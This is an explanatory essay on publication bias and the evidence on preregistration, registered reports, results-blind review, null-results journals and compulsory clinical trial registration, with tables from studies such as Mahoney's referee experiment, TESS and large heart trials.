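Even a specific plan works only if researchers follow it or disclose any changes. They may have good reasons to change it, such as broken equipment or a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. Disclosure lets readers judge whether the change affected the result. Pick and colleagues cite several reviews in which researchers had changed their preregistered hypotheses or departed from their analysis plans without saying so. They suggest this is one reason preregistration has shown so little effect on positive results.

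The recent preprint "Preregistration Works" compared 22 preregistered animal studies with 33 matched papers. The preregistered studies scored about 0.79 out of 1 for reporting quality, and the others scored about 0.6. But the researchers who ran the preregistered studies did not disclose 21.5% of the departures from their plans, and they justified only 3.4%. In *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, Grinschgl, Haji and colleagues objected to the preprint's title because laboratories that volunteer to preregister may already have better habits.

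O'Mahony made a small but unusually direct comparison of 12 registered reports with 12 ordinary articles that had been preregistered, so every paper had a plan to check. O'Mahony looked for hypotheses that authors had added, removed or substantially changed after writing the plan, and found some in the preregistered articles but none in the registered reports. With so few papers, this is only a hint, but it makes sense because referees of a registered report compare the finished paper with a plan they have already approved, whereas referees of a preregistered study may never open the plan.

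### A retraction, and the critics

In 2023, supporters of reform seemed to have strong evidence that better methods produce more reliable findings. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) described a project in which four laboratories tested new effects and then repeated each other's studies, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. According to Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, 86% of the replications succeeded and the effects were 97% as large as in the original studies. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the paper, said it showed that low replicability was "not inevitable".

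*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Bak-Coleman and Devezer had argued in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability was not the project's original outcome, and that the authors had not preregistered their analyses of it, despite claiming they had. The planned study asked instead whether investigating a phenomenon scientifically could itself affect it. The journal agreed in its retraction notice that the main analyses lacked preregistration, and added that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

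The journal asked a computer scientist who had blogged about the paper to help review the case. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, supported the retraction and wrote that the experience had weakened a previously favourable view of open-science reform. Some commenters on the post were less sure that the paper should have been retracted. One noted that unjustified causal claims and missing preregistration are common in published research, and that journals would have to retract "zillions of papers every month" if they applied the same standard throughout. Another was uncomfortable that the journal's own referees had pointed out several of the problems before publication. The authors hoped to submit a revised version, but one of the critics replied that the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper.

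The retraction removes a piece of evidence for the reforms but isn't evidence against them. The project had no comparison group working without the reforms, so it could not have shown that preregistration raised the replication rate. The case does show how readily people can accept a claim of preregistration without checking it. The plan and the paper were both available, but outsiders found the mismatch between them only after publication.

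Other critics think preregistration has received far too much attention. *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (Conway, 2026) responds to defenders who sent papers and arguments after an earlier post. In that post, Conway had used the comparison of 193 pairs of studies to argue that preregistration deserved at most a small role in quality control. Conway granted that preregistration can serve a "small-but-important function" but found no good evidence for making it central to psychology. Conway wrote that most of the replies described potential benefits without addressing the objections. Conway also argued that the case for preregistration depends on there being a replication crisis, which Conway doubts.

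The first argument is fairly strong, because preregistration has done little to change the share of positive results. The second is weaker. A field can benefit from seeing its null results even if it isn't in crisis, and readers have reason to want those results when well-powered replications fail for 45% of published claims. Conway's main evidence also excluded registered reports, so it provides little information about what happens when a journal promises to publish.

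### Testing the promise itself

A randomised trial could separate the effect of registered reports from the choices of the people who use them. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek et al., 2022) proposed such a trial, and the US National Science Foundation awarded a grant titled *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*. The same grant now funds a trial of a narrower policy, described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. When a referee asks for new data or analyses, the organisers randomly assign the manuscript to one of two groups. In one, the authors write a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves the plan. In the other, they revise the paper as usual.

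A pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, but only five had reached a final decision. That is too few to estimate an effect, and the Center has described the pilot mainly as a test of whether such a trial is feasible. The main outcome is the time until a final decision, but the organisers are also recording how often authors report null results. Because authors don't choose their group, a difference between the groups could not come from riskier hypotheses. But authors receive the promise after referees have seen the first results, so the trial will not show what happens when researchers have it from the beginning.

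The other recent evidence adds little. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a conference presentation, describes a systematic search for research on the format in psychology that found only limited evidence. In economics, BITSS (2026) describes a study of how many preregistered hypotheses have any available results eight or nine years later. It will show how often results go unreported when researchers preregister a study but no journal has committed to publishing it.

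For now, the evidence suggests that guaranteeing publication reduces publication bias more than preregistration alone. Preregistered studies have tended to have larger samples and better-justified sample sizes, but preregistration's effect on the share of positive results is uncertain and probably modest. Registered reports contain many more null results, as we would expect from the incentives. Some of that difference surely comes from replications and risky hypotheses, and some may come from stricter refereeing. Nobody has yet compared equally detailed, equally refereed plans with and without a promise of publication, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the promise itself. Guaranteed publication also leaves some rewards for positive results in place. O'Mahony found that even among registered reports, papers with more positive findings were cited more.

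## What happened when reviewers could not see the results?

In results-blind review, referees judge a study without seeing its results. Unlike in a registered report, the study may already be finished and its author may know what it found. Journals could therefore use results-blind review to publish null results from older, unpublished studies, but it cannot undo choices the author made during the study.

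Experiments on referees suggest that hiding results should help, because referees tend to rate the same methods lower when they dislike the findings. Journals that tried it had mixed experiences. One editorial team said it was unlikely to repeat the exercise, and another journal closed its pilot after about four years. The journals that took the idea further asked for study plans instead of finished studies.

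### Same methods, different results

Walster and Cleary, in *A proposal for a new editorial policy in the social sciences* (1970), argued that journals should decide whether to publish a paper without seeing its results. Their article opens with a joke about a young prisoner who escapes into the desert, finds only sand, and comes back half dead. An old prisoner answers "So who publishes negative results?" when the young man asks why he never mentioned trying the same thing twenty years earlier.

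*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) tested whether referees were part of the problem. Mahoney invented a study of whether children lose interest in an activity after adults stop rewarding them for it, and sent versions of the paper to 75 referees. They had all reviewed for a journal that favoured using rewards, so Mahoney assumed they would want the rewards to work. Every version had the same introduction and methods. Some referees saw results that supported their presumed view, some saw the opposite, and others saw mixed results with a discussion that leaned one way or the other. One group saw no results and was told that the editor would check them later.

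The table gives the average ratings from the 67 referees who replied, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Version of the paper | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supported the referees' view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results contradicted it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, supportive discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, critical discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

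A typing error in Mahoney's manuscript provided another, unplanned test. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Three of the 12 referees who saw welcome results pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones.

The paper without results did about as well as the one with welcome results. This is encouraging for results-blind review, but the referees may have assumed the study would come out as they expected. Only 5 of the 14 referees who saw no results noticed the impossible grouping, so hiding the results did not make them especially careful. The groups of referees were also small. And the unwelcome results contradicted a theory the referees probably held, which may provoke more resistance than an ordinary null result.

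Emerson, Leopold and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2010 that came closer to the ordinary case. They made up a trial of whether surgical patients benefit from an extra day of antibiotics and wrote two versions of the paper, a positive one in which one treatment did better and a null one in which neither did. Of the 210 referees who returned reviews, 97% of those with the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those with the null version. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the gap was 98% to 71% at one of the two participating orthopaedic journals and 97% to 90% at the other, where the difference could have been chance. Both versions contained the same five deliberate errors. Referees found an average of 0.85 of them in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one, so they missed most of the errors in both but were more lenient with the positive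 version.

The bias is sometimes smaller. In *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic describes an experiment in which Elson, Huff and Utz added a fake abstract to the submissions to a 2015 psychology conference. The 127 reviewers scored the version with a significant result about one point higher out of ten. The organisers doubted that this difference would have noticeably affected which abstracts got in. Their reviewers may have been unusually alert to publication bias, since the conference had invited Neuroskeptic, who often writes about it, to give the keynote.

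Referees also have some reason to look harder at null results. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, give the example of a study with 20% power, which would miss a real effect four times in five. A null result from it therefore means very little. But if the same study finds a significant effect, referees may be impressed that the effect showed up in such a small sample. They should be suspicious of both results, because a larger share of the significant findings from weak studies are false positives. A referee who has to judge the design before seeing the results cannot excuse a small sample because it produced a striking result.

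### Choices that referees still cannot see

Suppose a team tests a memory supplement using ten measures of memory and finds a significant improvement on one. It writes a methods section that mentions only that measure, removes the results and submits the paper for results-blind review. The referees see a clear hypothesis and a sensible test, so they accept it. Hiding the results from them does not make a false positive less likely. An AI developer could cause the same problem by choosing a benchmark's scoring rule after seeing which rule favoured its model.

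Results-blind review could still discourage p-hacking in future studies. A team would gain less by trying ten measures if it knew from the start that a journal would ignore its results. Button and colleagues expected researchers to adapt in this way but said this needed measuring. Researchers would have to know, while planning a study, that a good journal would review it without the results, and an optional trial at one journal can hardly assure them of that.

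### Four journals try it

*Comparative Political Studies*, a political science journal, tried results-free review in a special issue. The guest editors, Findley, Jensen and colleagues, describe what they learned in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (2016). They invited plans for new studies as well as finished papers with the results removed, and received 19 submissions. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight papers without sending them to referees. Referees reviewed the other ten, and the journal accepted three.

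None of the three teams knew its results when the referees made their decision, because two had not yet collected data and the third had not analysed its data. The special issue therefore provides little evidence about what happens when authors know their results and referees don't.

One of the three studies, by Bush and colleagues, found no evidence that displaying images of the United Arab Emirates' leaders increased support for its government. Further checks suggested that low statistical power or poor measurement was unlikely to explain the null result. In an interview with The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, Bush and colleagues said the promise of publication had been "liberating" and that they were relieved, especially as junior academics, that the work would still count. But they felt bound to the accepted plan even after thinking of useful changes.

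The guest editors recommended the process as one option among several. Referees turned down 37% of review requests, compared with the journal's usual 47%, and the guest editors thought the reviews were better than average, though they acknowledged that they could not compare the same papers under ordinary review. The journal's permanent editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, agreed in principle that the method should reduce publication bias, but told The Monkey Cage they were unlikely to repeat it. They pointed out that authors could still search their data before writing the design, or preregister several designs and submit only the one that worked. They also doubted that studies with null results were a good use of the journal's limited space.

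*BMC Psychology* ran a purer test, in which the experiments were already complete. From December 2016, authors could choose at submission to have their results withheld. Referees first judged the rationale and methods. If they approved, they read the full paper to check that the results and conclusions fitted the stated aims. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* (Button, Clark and colleagues), a progress report, counted 50 submissions since the launch, of which 14 had opted in. Six of these had received a first decision, and one had passed both stages and been accepted. First decisions took 46 days on average, compared with 82 for the journal's standard submissions, though six papers are too few to show that the method is faster.

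Button and colleagues concluded that the process was feasible and hoped to run a randomised trial next. According to BMC Psychology, the pilot ended in 2020 and the journal no longer offers results-free review. Low uptake was probably one obstacle, since 36 of the first 50 authors did not take part. Authors also have to write up a null result before any journal can treat it fairly. Button and colleagues' 2016 editorial cites a survey by Franco and colleagues, in which 15 of 26 authors suggested they had left null findings unwritten because they saw little chance of publishing them.

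In the other two trials, researchers submitted plans before collecting data, so these were registered reports under different names. The *Journal of Accounting Research* received 71 proposals for a conference issue and accepted eight after at least two rounds of revision. *No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) compared the finished articles with what the journal usually published. The conference authors had put more work into planning and collecting data, and their results were weaker than readers would normally expect. Several papers could have looked stronger if their authors had been free to choose which hypotheses and subsamples to highlight.

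The accounting papers were less polished as a result. Once a journal has promised to publish, authors have little reason to run helpful extra analyses or rewrite a muddled argument. Bloomfield and colleagues also surveyed people who had published in the ordinary way, and received nearly 300 replies. Respondents generally thought that freedom to revise after seeing the data improved papers, but they worried about authors choosing which measures and analyses to report. One professor, quoted in *No System is Perfect*, recalled dropping half of a doctoral experiment because the effect had not appeared there. The dissertation committee had recommended the cut, arguing that this half mattered less to the theory and that the paper would be easier to follow without it. The professor still felt "a little uncomfortable" about it. A plan approved in advance would have revealed the omission, which referees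 could not have spotted in a results-blind version of the paper.

Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that registration usefully complements ordinary review but is unlikely to replace it. The *Journal of Accounting Research* held a second registered reports conference in 2021. According to its *News and Updates*, the journal will require preregistration for new studies that generate their own data from January 2027.

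The *Journal of Development Economics* went furthest. In March 2018 it began a pilot in which it reviewed study proposals before the authors had collected or accessed the data. The Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), which promotes such reforms, helped with the pilot. It ended in November 2019, and BITSS's *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics* reports that the option is now permanent because authors were interested and the editors' experience was positive. This shows that an economics journal can run the process, but the editors' satisfaction is not evidence that publication bias has fallen. The format may suit development economics better than most fields because many of its researchers run large field experiments that they have to plan in detail anyway.

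Results-blind review of finished work is still available in some places. Replication Research, for example, offers it on request, according to its *Submissions* page, but only for reproductions, which reanalyse the data from an earlier study. This is a sensible use, because an author following a published analysis has fewer hidden choices to make.

### What would a null result be worth?

Findley and colleagues had feared that authors would submit long lists of hypotheses so that at least one would succeed. Some did, but the referees noticed and objected. Their most common complaint was too little attention to theory. When a paper includes a striking result, referees can ask which theory would explain it. Without results, they have to decide whether the theory is plausible and whether the proposed test would provide any evidence for or against it. For every submission that involved fieldwork,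 at least one referee also asked whether the authors understood the country well enough to run the study and interpret it.

Statistical power also matters more when referees cannot see the results, because they have to consider how informative a null result would be. Researchers in the accounting trial responded by proposing larger samples than usual. Even so, the referees found proposals hard to judge without knowing which analyses had "worked".

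A null result can be uninteresting even when a study has good statistical power. Referees for the political science issue repeatedly asked whether a study would advance the debate if its hypotheses failed. For many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones, they thought it would not. Sometimes they had never believed the theory. Findley and colleagues give the example of a study testing whether sunspots influence social movements. Few people would learn much from finding that they don't. In other cases, a simpler explanation already seemed likely, or the experiment was so far removed from the theory that a null result would cast doubt only on the experiment.

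These objections are reasonable, but they show that referees can still favour certain findings when they can't see the results. A referee may approve a study because a positive result would be exciting, without asking what a null result would add. Matt Winters, who reviewed for the special issue, told The Monkey Cage that papers are more enjoyable to read when authors have results to trumpet. Reviewing without results made Winters think harder about what makes a research question worthwhile.

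When reviewers cannot see the results, authors may choose questions for which any answer would be useful. For example, some theories predict that giving local governments more control over spending reduces corruption, and others predict that it increases it. A well-designed study could count against one of them even if it found no effect. The guest editors disagreed about whether this would be good for political science. Some welcomed a steadily growing body of tested theories, including those that failed. Others feared that researchers would avoid large, risky questions because referees would see too little value in a null result. The editors received no qualitative studies, perhaps because researchers doing historical or ethnographic work often develop their theory while examining the evidence and cannot easily describe one without the other.

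Referees may also try to guess the missing results. Some reviewers for the special issue refused to believe that the papers were truly results-free and called the idea naive. Findley and colleagues worried that if researchers submitted their backlog of unpublished null results to a journal with results-free review, its referees would come to expect null results.

An invented example shows how this could happen when authors already know their findings. Suppose an ordinary journal accepts 90% of positive papers and 20% of null ones, while a results-blind option accepts half of each. Authors then have a reason to choose the blind option only if their results are null. Not everyone will act on this, so suppose that half of 40 authors with null results choose it, along with a tenth of 60 with positive results. The referees would receive 20 null papers and 6 positive ones, so they could guess "null"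 every time and be right about 77% of the time. A journal could prevent this by hiding the results of every paper it receives. Registered reports also reduce the problem, because the authors don't yet know what they will find.

### Approving extra analyses before anyone runs them

Most papers still reach journals with their results included. Referees then often ask for more data or another analysis, and an unfavourable result could get the paper rejected. Suppose an effect is real and a referee wants three more experiments, each with 80% power. The chance that all three detect the effect is $0.8^3 = 0.51$, so an honest author has a 49% chance of getting at least one null result. This gives authors a strong reason to keep adjusting the new analyses until they agree with the old ones.

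The Center for Open Science is testing a policy called registered revisions, in which a journal commits to publishing a paper once it approves a plan for the extra work referees have requested. The journal then can't reject the paper because the new results are unfavourable. Authors can also settle any disagreement about what a referee wanted before spending months on new experiments.

The Center's first attempt at a randomised trial of this policy never launched. Haber explains in *What is in the Registered Revisions Meta Trial Development and Pilot Report?* that a single trial across many journals was too rigid, too hard to coordinate, and gave journals too little incentive to take part. The Center replaced it with a "meta trial", in which each journal runs its own small randomised trial and adapts some details to its usual practice. The organisers design the trials so that the results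 can be combined. They borrowed the approach from medicine, where several hospitals often contribute patients to one study.

The Center reported on its seven-journal pilot in September 2026. The organisers ended up with templates that follow the normal steps of peer review and add specific instructions for authors, editors and referees. They also give each journal what Haber calls a "study-in-a-kit", with shared ethics approval, data management and analysis code. Editors record consent and track papers in a separate web application, so journals don't have to alter their own submission software. The findings cover how to run such a trial but not whether the policy changes what journals publish.

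Even if the full trial succeeds, registered revisions will protect only the new analyses. A journal can still reject a paper for its null findings before anyone proposes a revision.

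## Why did journals for null results change so little?

Since the late 1990s, researchers and publishers have repeatedly founded journals for null results that ordinary journals might reject. Most have closed, and the best-known survivor publishes about five papers a year. The main difficulty seems to be that researchers seldom write up null results at all. Having a place to submit them gives researchers little reason to start.

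### Two journals from 2002

The Journal of Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis has published psychology experiments with null results since June 2002. It appears online twice a year and is free to read. According to its *About JASNH* page, the journal looks for sound methods and sufficient statistical power. By February 2026 it had published 129 articles. Some address unusual questions, such as whether owl droppings change the behaviour of laboratory rats. Others are more consequential. In 2009, for example, a team reported failing to replicate a 2006 study linking cleanliness and morality.

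The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* opened the same year and closed in 2017. It published 23 articles in 2015 and 15 in its final volume. Its 206 papers have received about 2,700 citations, according to Rankless' citation statistics page, *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* (2025). That is an average of 13 each, though a few popular papers could account for much of the total.

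BMC presented the closure of the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* as a success. In the closing statement, copied on a ScholarWorks library catalogue page, BMC argued that many other journals had followed this one in publishing null results, so the journal had "succeeded in its mission" and science no longer needed it. A few months earlier, BMC (2017) had announced that *BMC Research Notes* would focus on short reports, including null results, from every scientific and clinical discipline.

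Other journals had become willing to consider null results. *Diamonds in the rough* (Zimmerman, 2018) lists several, including *PLOS ONE* and *PeerJ*, which put sound methods ahead of novelty. *PLOS ONE* started a collection of null and inconclusive results in 2015, when it was the world's largest journal by number of papers, according to Editage. Zimmerman suggests that competition from such journals may have made those specializing in null results unsustainable.

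But a journal can be open to null results without receiving many. If these journals were meant to get researchers to publish null results, there is little sign that they succeeded, at least in psychology. In the 2021 comparison with registered reports, 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, even though a null-results journal for psychology had existed for well over a decade.

### Journals that closed sooner

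*Negative results* (Teixeira da Silva, 2015) listed 13 outlets devoted to null results, including a section of an existing journal and a university database. Only five were still active in June 2015. The table shows what happened to some of them and to one later journal.

| Journal | Started | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal of Negative Observations in Genetic Oncology | 1997 | Inactive by 2015 |
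| Journal of Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis | 2002 | Still publishing in 2026 |
| Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine | 2002 | Closed in 2017 |
| Journal of Negative Results – Ecology and Evolutionary Biology | 2002 | Inactive by 2015 |
| Journal of Spurious Correlations | 2005 | Inactive by 2015 |
| New Negatives in Plant Science | 2014 | Closed by September 2016 |

Elsevier, a large publisher, ran the last of these. *Why science needs to publish negative results* (Granqvist, 2015) described it as a pilot for a possible series of "New Negatives in…" journals. Scientists reacted warmly to the launch, but Elsevier discontinued the journal about two years later.

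According to Museum of Failure's *Failure Journals*, scientists in many fields also applauded the idea of the *Journal of Trial and Error*, which published its first issue in 2020, but most hesitated or refused when the founders asked whether they would submit anything. The museum, which tried and failed to launch a journal of its own, cites an unpublished 2023 count of 19 journals and projects for null or inconclusive results, only five of which were still active.

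People still keep founding journals for null results. Cambridge University Press launched *Experimental Results* in 2019 (Times Higher Education, *New journal to publish ‘negative’ results and reproducibility disputes*, 2019). *The Value of Publishing Negative Results in Neuroscience* (Ferraioli, 2024) argued for publishing null results and appeared in the first volume of another such journal.

### Most null results never became papers

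Researchers who study the file drawer of unpublished studies usually have to guess what is in it. For *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could examine the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, referees review the proposals, and the programme requires adequate statistical power, so its null results can't be dismissed as the product of careless or tiny studies.

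Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on the 249 studies that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies they could not trace. For 221 studies, they established the result and what had happened to the study. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

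| What happened | Null (48 studies) | Mixed (82) | Strong (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 (65%) | 10 (12%) | 4 (4%) |
| Written up but unpublished | 7 (15%) | 32 (39%) | 31 (34%) |
| Published | 10 (21%) | 40 (49%) | 56 (62%) |
| Published, as a share of those written up | 59% | 56% | 64% |

Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, but once researchers had written a paper, its result hardly affected its chance of publication. If journals had published the written-up null results at the same rate as the strong ones, 11 null results would have appeared instead of 10. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had published the same share of them as before, about 27 would have appeared.

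These figures do not rule out bias by journals. Authors wrote up only 17 null results, too few to reveal a moderate bias, and they probably chose the ones most likely to be published. Expecting rejection can also stop authors from writing a paper. Of the 26 authors who explained by email why they had not written up null results, 15 had expected rejection, nine had given the study a lower priority and turned to other projects, and two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those two papers would not learn that a better study had failed to find the same result.

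Psychologists led about a quarter of the TESS studies, and they had a journal for null results throughout the period. Franco and colleagues still recommended creating new outlets, but they specified "high-status" ones. They also suggested that funders could penalize researchers who don't write up their results.

The problem persisted after open-science reforms became popular. In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) followed later TESS projects and again traced the missing results to researchers who had not written them up. According to a summary of their working paper, statistical significance strongly influenced whether researchers wrote and submitted a paper, but not whether a submitted paper was published. Broad journals such as *PLOS ONE* were well established by then, so a shortage of willing journals is an unlikely explanation.

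### Why a new journal adds so little reward

According to Open Pharma, writing up a null result takes time and leads only to a paper in a journal with a lower impact factor, which is the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive. A researcher could spend that time on work with a better chance of reaching a prestigious journal.

In the registered-report example, which used invented numbers, a paper was worth 100 points, and ordinary journals published 90% of positive papers and 20% of null ones. Suppose a new journal publishes 90% of the null papers it receives, but a paper there is worth only 20 points. If a researcher with a null result tries an ordinary journal first and the new one second, the chance of publication rises from 20% to 92%, but the expected reward rises only from 20 points to about 34. Writing up a positive result would earn 90 points on average for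 the same effort. To match that, a paper in the new journal would have to be worth about 97 points, almost as much as one in an ordinary journal.

Real papers in these journals had little chance of earning that much. None of the outlets on Teixeira da Silva's list had an impact factor, and many countries reward scientists for publishing in journals that have one, sometimes with money. Anyone reading a CV can also see from the journal's name that the study "failed". A null paper in *PLOS ONE* avoids that label, but it may still attract fewer citations. Martínez–Abraín points out in *Why do ecologists aim to get positive results?*, for instance, that ecology papers that support their hypothesis receive more citations than those that don't.

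Citation counts can also understate the effect of a null result. *The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025) quotes a US materials scientist whose paper showed that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives. Other researchers read the paper and essentially abandoned the topic, so few went on to publish work that cited it.

### What researchers say holds them back

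The coal example comes from a survey that Emery and colleagues conducted for the publisher Springer Nature between November 2024 and January 2025. They received usable answers from 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. Of the respondents, 53% had worked on a project that produced solely or mostly null results. Among researchers with null results, 68% had shared them in some form, often in conversation or at a conference, but only 30% had submitted a paper on them to a journal.

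*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of the survey report, covers the reasons, focusing on 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought sharing them was important but had never tried to. Respondents could choose more than one concern.

| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept null results | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to choose | 52% |
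| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive to share | 32% |
| Peers may think less of the author | 21% |
| Feeling embarrassed or like a failure | 16% |
| Harm to the author's career | 13% |

Practical obstacles and weak rewards rank well ahead of shame here, although the Museum of Failure blames fear for the collapse of these journals. The fear may also be exaggerated. Among 1,228 researchers who had published a null paper, 20% said it had helped their career and 6% said it had hurt it. But these researchers had all managed to publish, and not necessarily in a journal with "null" or "negative" in its name.

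Of the researchers who had submitted a null paper, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one. The survey had no such question about positive papers, so it can't show whether null papers did worse. A medical researcher in Denmark said a journal rejected one paper after six months of extra work, and the team then spent two years trying 11 more. They had to make the paper sound less null to get it published.

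The sample probably overstates interest in null results. Springer Nature recruited people through its own websites, mailing lists and social media, and those who care about the subject were more likely to respond. The publisher also runs journals that accept null results, so it has a commercial interest in encouraging authors to submit them.

### Other reasons for leaving work unpublished

Some studies go unpublished for reasons unrelated to their results. In Dynamic Ecology's *What if publication bias isn’t that?* (2026), the ecologist Jeremy Fox argues that researchers often run out of time or lose interest. He cites a 2003 study in which Julia Koricheva asked people who had written ecology theses in Finland and Sweden why some chapters had never become journal articles. Most said they had lacked time or moved to another topic, and non-significant results were no more common in the unpublished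 chapters than in the published ones. In a new survey of social scientists who run experiments, lack of time was again the main reason for abandoning projects, and respondents never gave non-significance as the reason a submitted paper went unpublished.

Fox also questions a common method of detecting publication bias. Researchers plot each study's effect against its precision, which should give a roughly symmetrical funnel. A lopsided funnel may mean that small studies with null results are missing. But in two of the most lopsided examples from Fox's collection of 467 ecological meta-analyses, one or two prolific laboratories contributed many of the unusual results. Differences between laboratories could therefore produce the same shape even if no studies were missing.

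This is a good reason not to infer from a lopsided chart that many null results went unpublished. It is less persuasive against Franco and colleagues, who knew what the unpublished studies had found. If lack of time affected all results equally, authors would not have left 65% of null results unwritten and only 4% of strong ones. "No time" can also mean "no time for this result", as it apparently did for the nine authors who moved on to other projects. Koricheva's finding may be consistent with theirs, because doctoral students have to write their thesis chapters whatever they find. Those null results had therefore already been written up, while most of the TESS ones never were.

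### What the journals achieved

The specialist journals did preserve some useful evidence. BMC gathered the null randomised trials from the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* into a collection, which helps anyone conducting a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. On a narrow question, even a tiny journal can change the result of a meta-analysis. Suppose three equally large trials of a treatment found improvements of 6, 5 and 4 points, for an average of 5. Adding two trials of the same size that found no improvement would reduce the average to 3.

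The journals may also have made null results more respectable. The psychology journal's publisher explicitly aimed to change the view that null results are necessarily bad, according to Improbable Research's *Window envelopes*. Attitudes have moved in that direction. Zimmerman notes that a 2017 European code of conduct urged researchers and journals to treat negative results as equally worthy of publication, and that one scientific society had begun offering a prize for them. Nobody has shown how much the journals contributed to this change, but they demonstrated early on that null results could pass peer review.

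The history of null-results journals suggests that a separate reward does little while the main measure of success stays the same. These journals add a small reward, but hiring committees and funders still look for citations and papers in prestigious journals. Registered reports give researchers credit for null results in journals where they already want to publish. Researchers had published 483 registered reports by 2021, while the two null-results journals founded in 2002 have published 335 papers between them over a much longer time. If the same is true of AI, a separate hallucination benchmark will do little to discourage guessing while developers still compete mainly on accuracy.

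The journals may also have failed because most were small and few researchers knew about them. In the Springer Nature survey, only 15% of respondents could think of a journal that encouraged null results. Better publicity might have brought in more papers, but perhaps not many. Of the researchers who had null results, 30% had submitted them to a journal, and the figure was only 34% among those who knew of some support for sharing such results. BITSS describes a randomised trial that could provide better evidence, since it tests whether authors leave preregistered results unreported for lack of awareness, engagement or resources.

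## Did compulsory registration work better than voluntary reform?

Compulsory registration put far more studies on record than voluntary reform did, but it did not ensure that researchers reported what they had registered. Nearly 30% of the US trials that should have public results still have none, and leading medical journals often printed papers with undisclosed departures from the registered plan. A large study of economics, released in November 2026, suggests that many results from registered studies go unreported for reasons other than being null.

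### Who could make it compulsory

The founders of null-results journals could only invite papers, but leading journals can refuse to publish a study, governments can fine its sponsor, and funders can withhold the next grant.

In 1997 the US Congress passed a law creating ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical trials, which opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include several of the most prestigious medical journals, made registration a condition of publication. Researchers who did not register risked finishing an expensive trial that no major journal would publish. But editors could not enforce the rule on researchers who never submitted a paper, so trial results could still go unpublished.

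A 2007 US law and a 2016 rule require the people responsible for certain clinical trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. They must also post summary results in the registry within 12 months of finishing data collection on the main outcome, so a null result becomes public even if no journal publishes it.

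The detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry are exempt, including observational studies, tests of behavioural treatments and the earliest trials of new drugs. A late-stage trial of a blood-pressure drug would normally have to report, but a trial of an exercise programme would not.

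### Fewer successes in large heart trials

If researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the data, more trials will appear to succeed. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a change in the success rate after registration began. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

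| | Published before 2000 | Published 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment did significantly better on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If those teams had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

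Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Newer trials might have compared treatments with effective drugs, which are harder to beat than placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed. Publication bias is an unlikely cause because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Fewer promising heart drugs were reaching approval, but nearly all the trials in the study tested treatments that other researchers had already studied. Better ordinary care is harder to rule out, since it leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a more direct part in the later trials, and may have favoured questions whose answers were uncertain.

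Among the listed trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, roughly 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. So the fall didn't happen just because earlier trials more often measured intermediate signs, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths.

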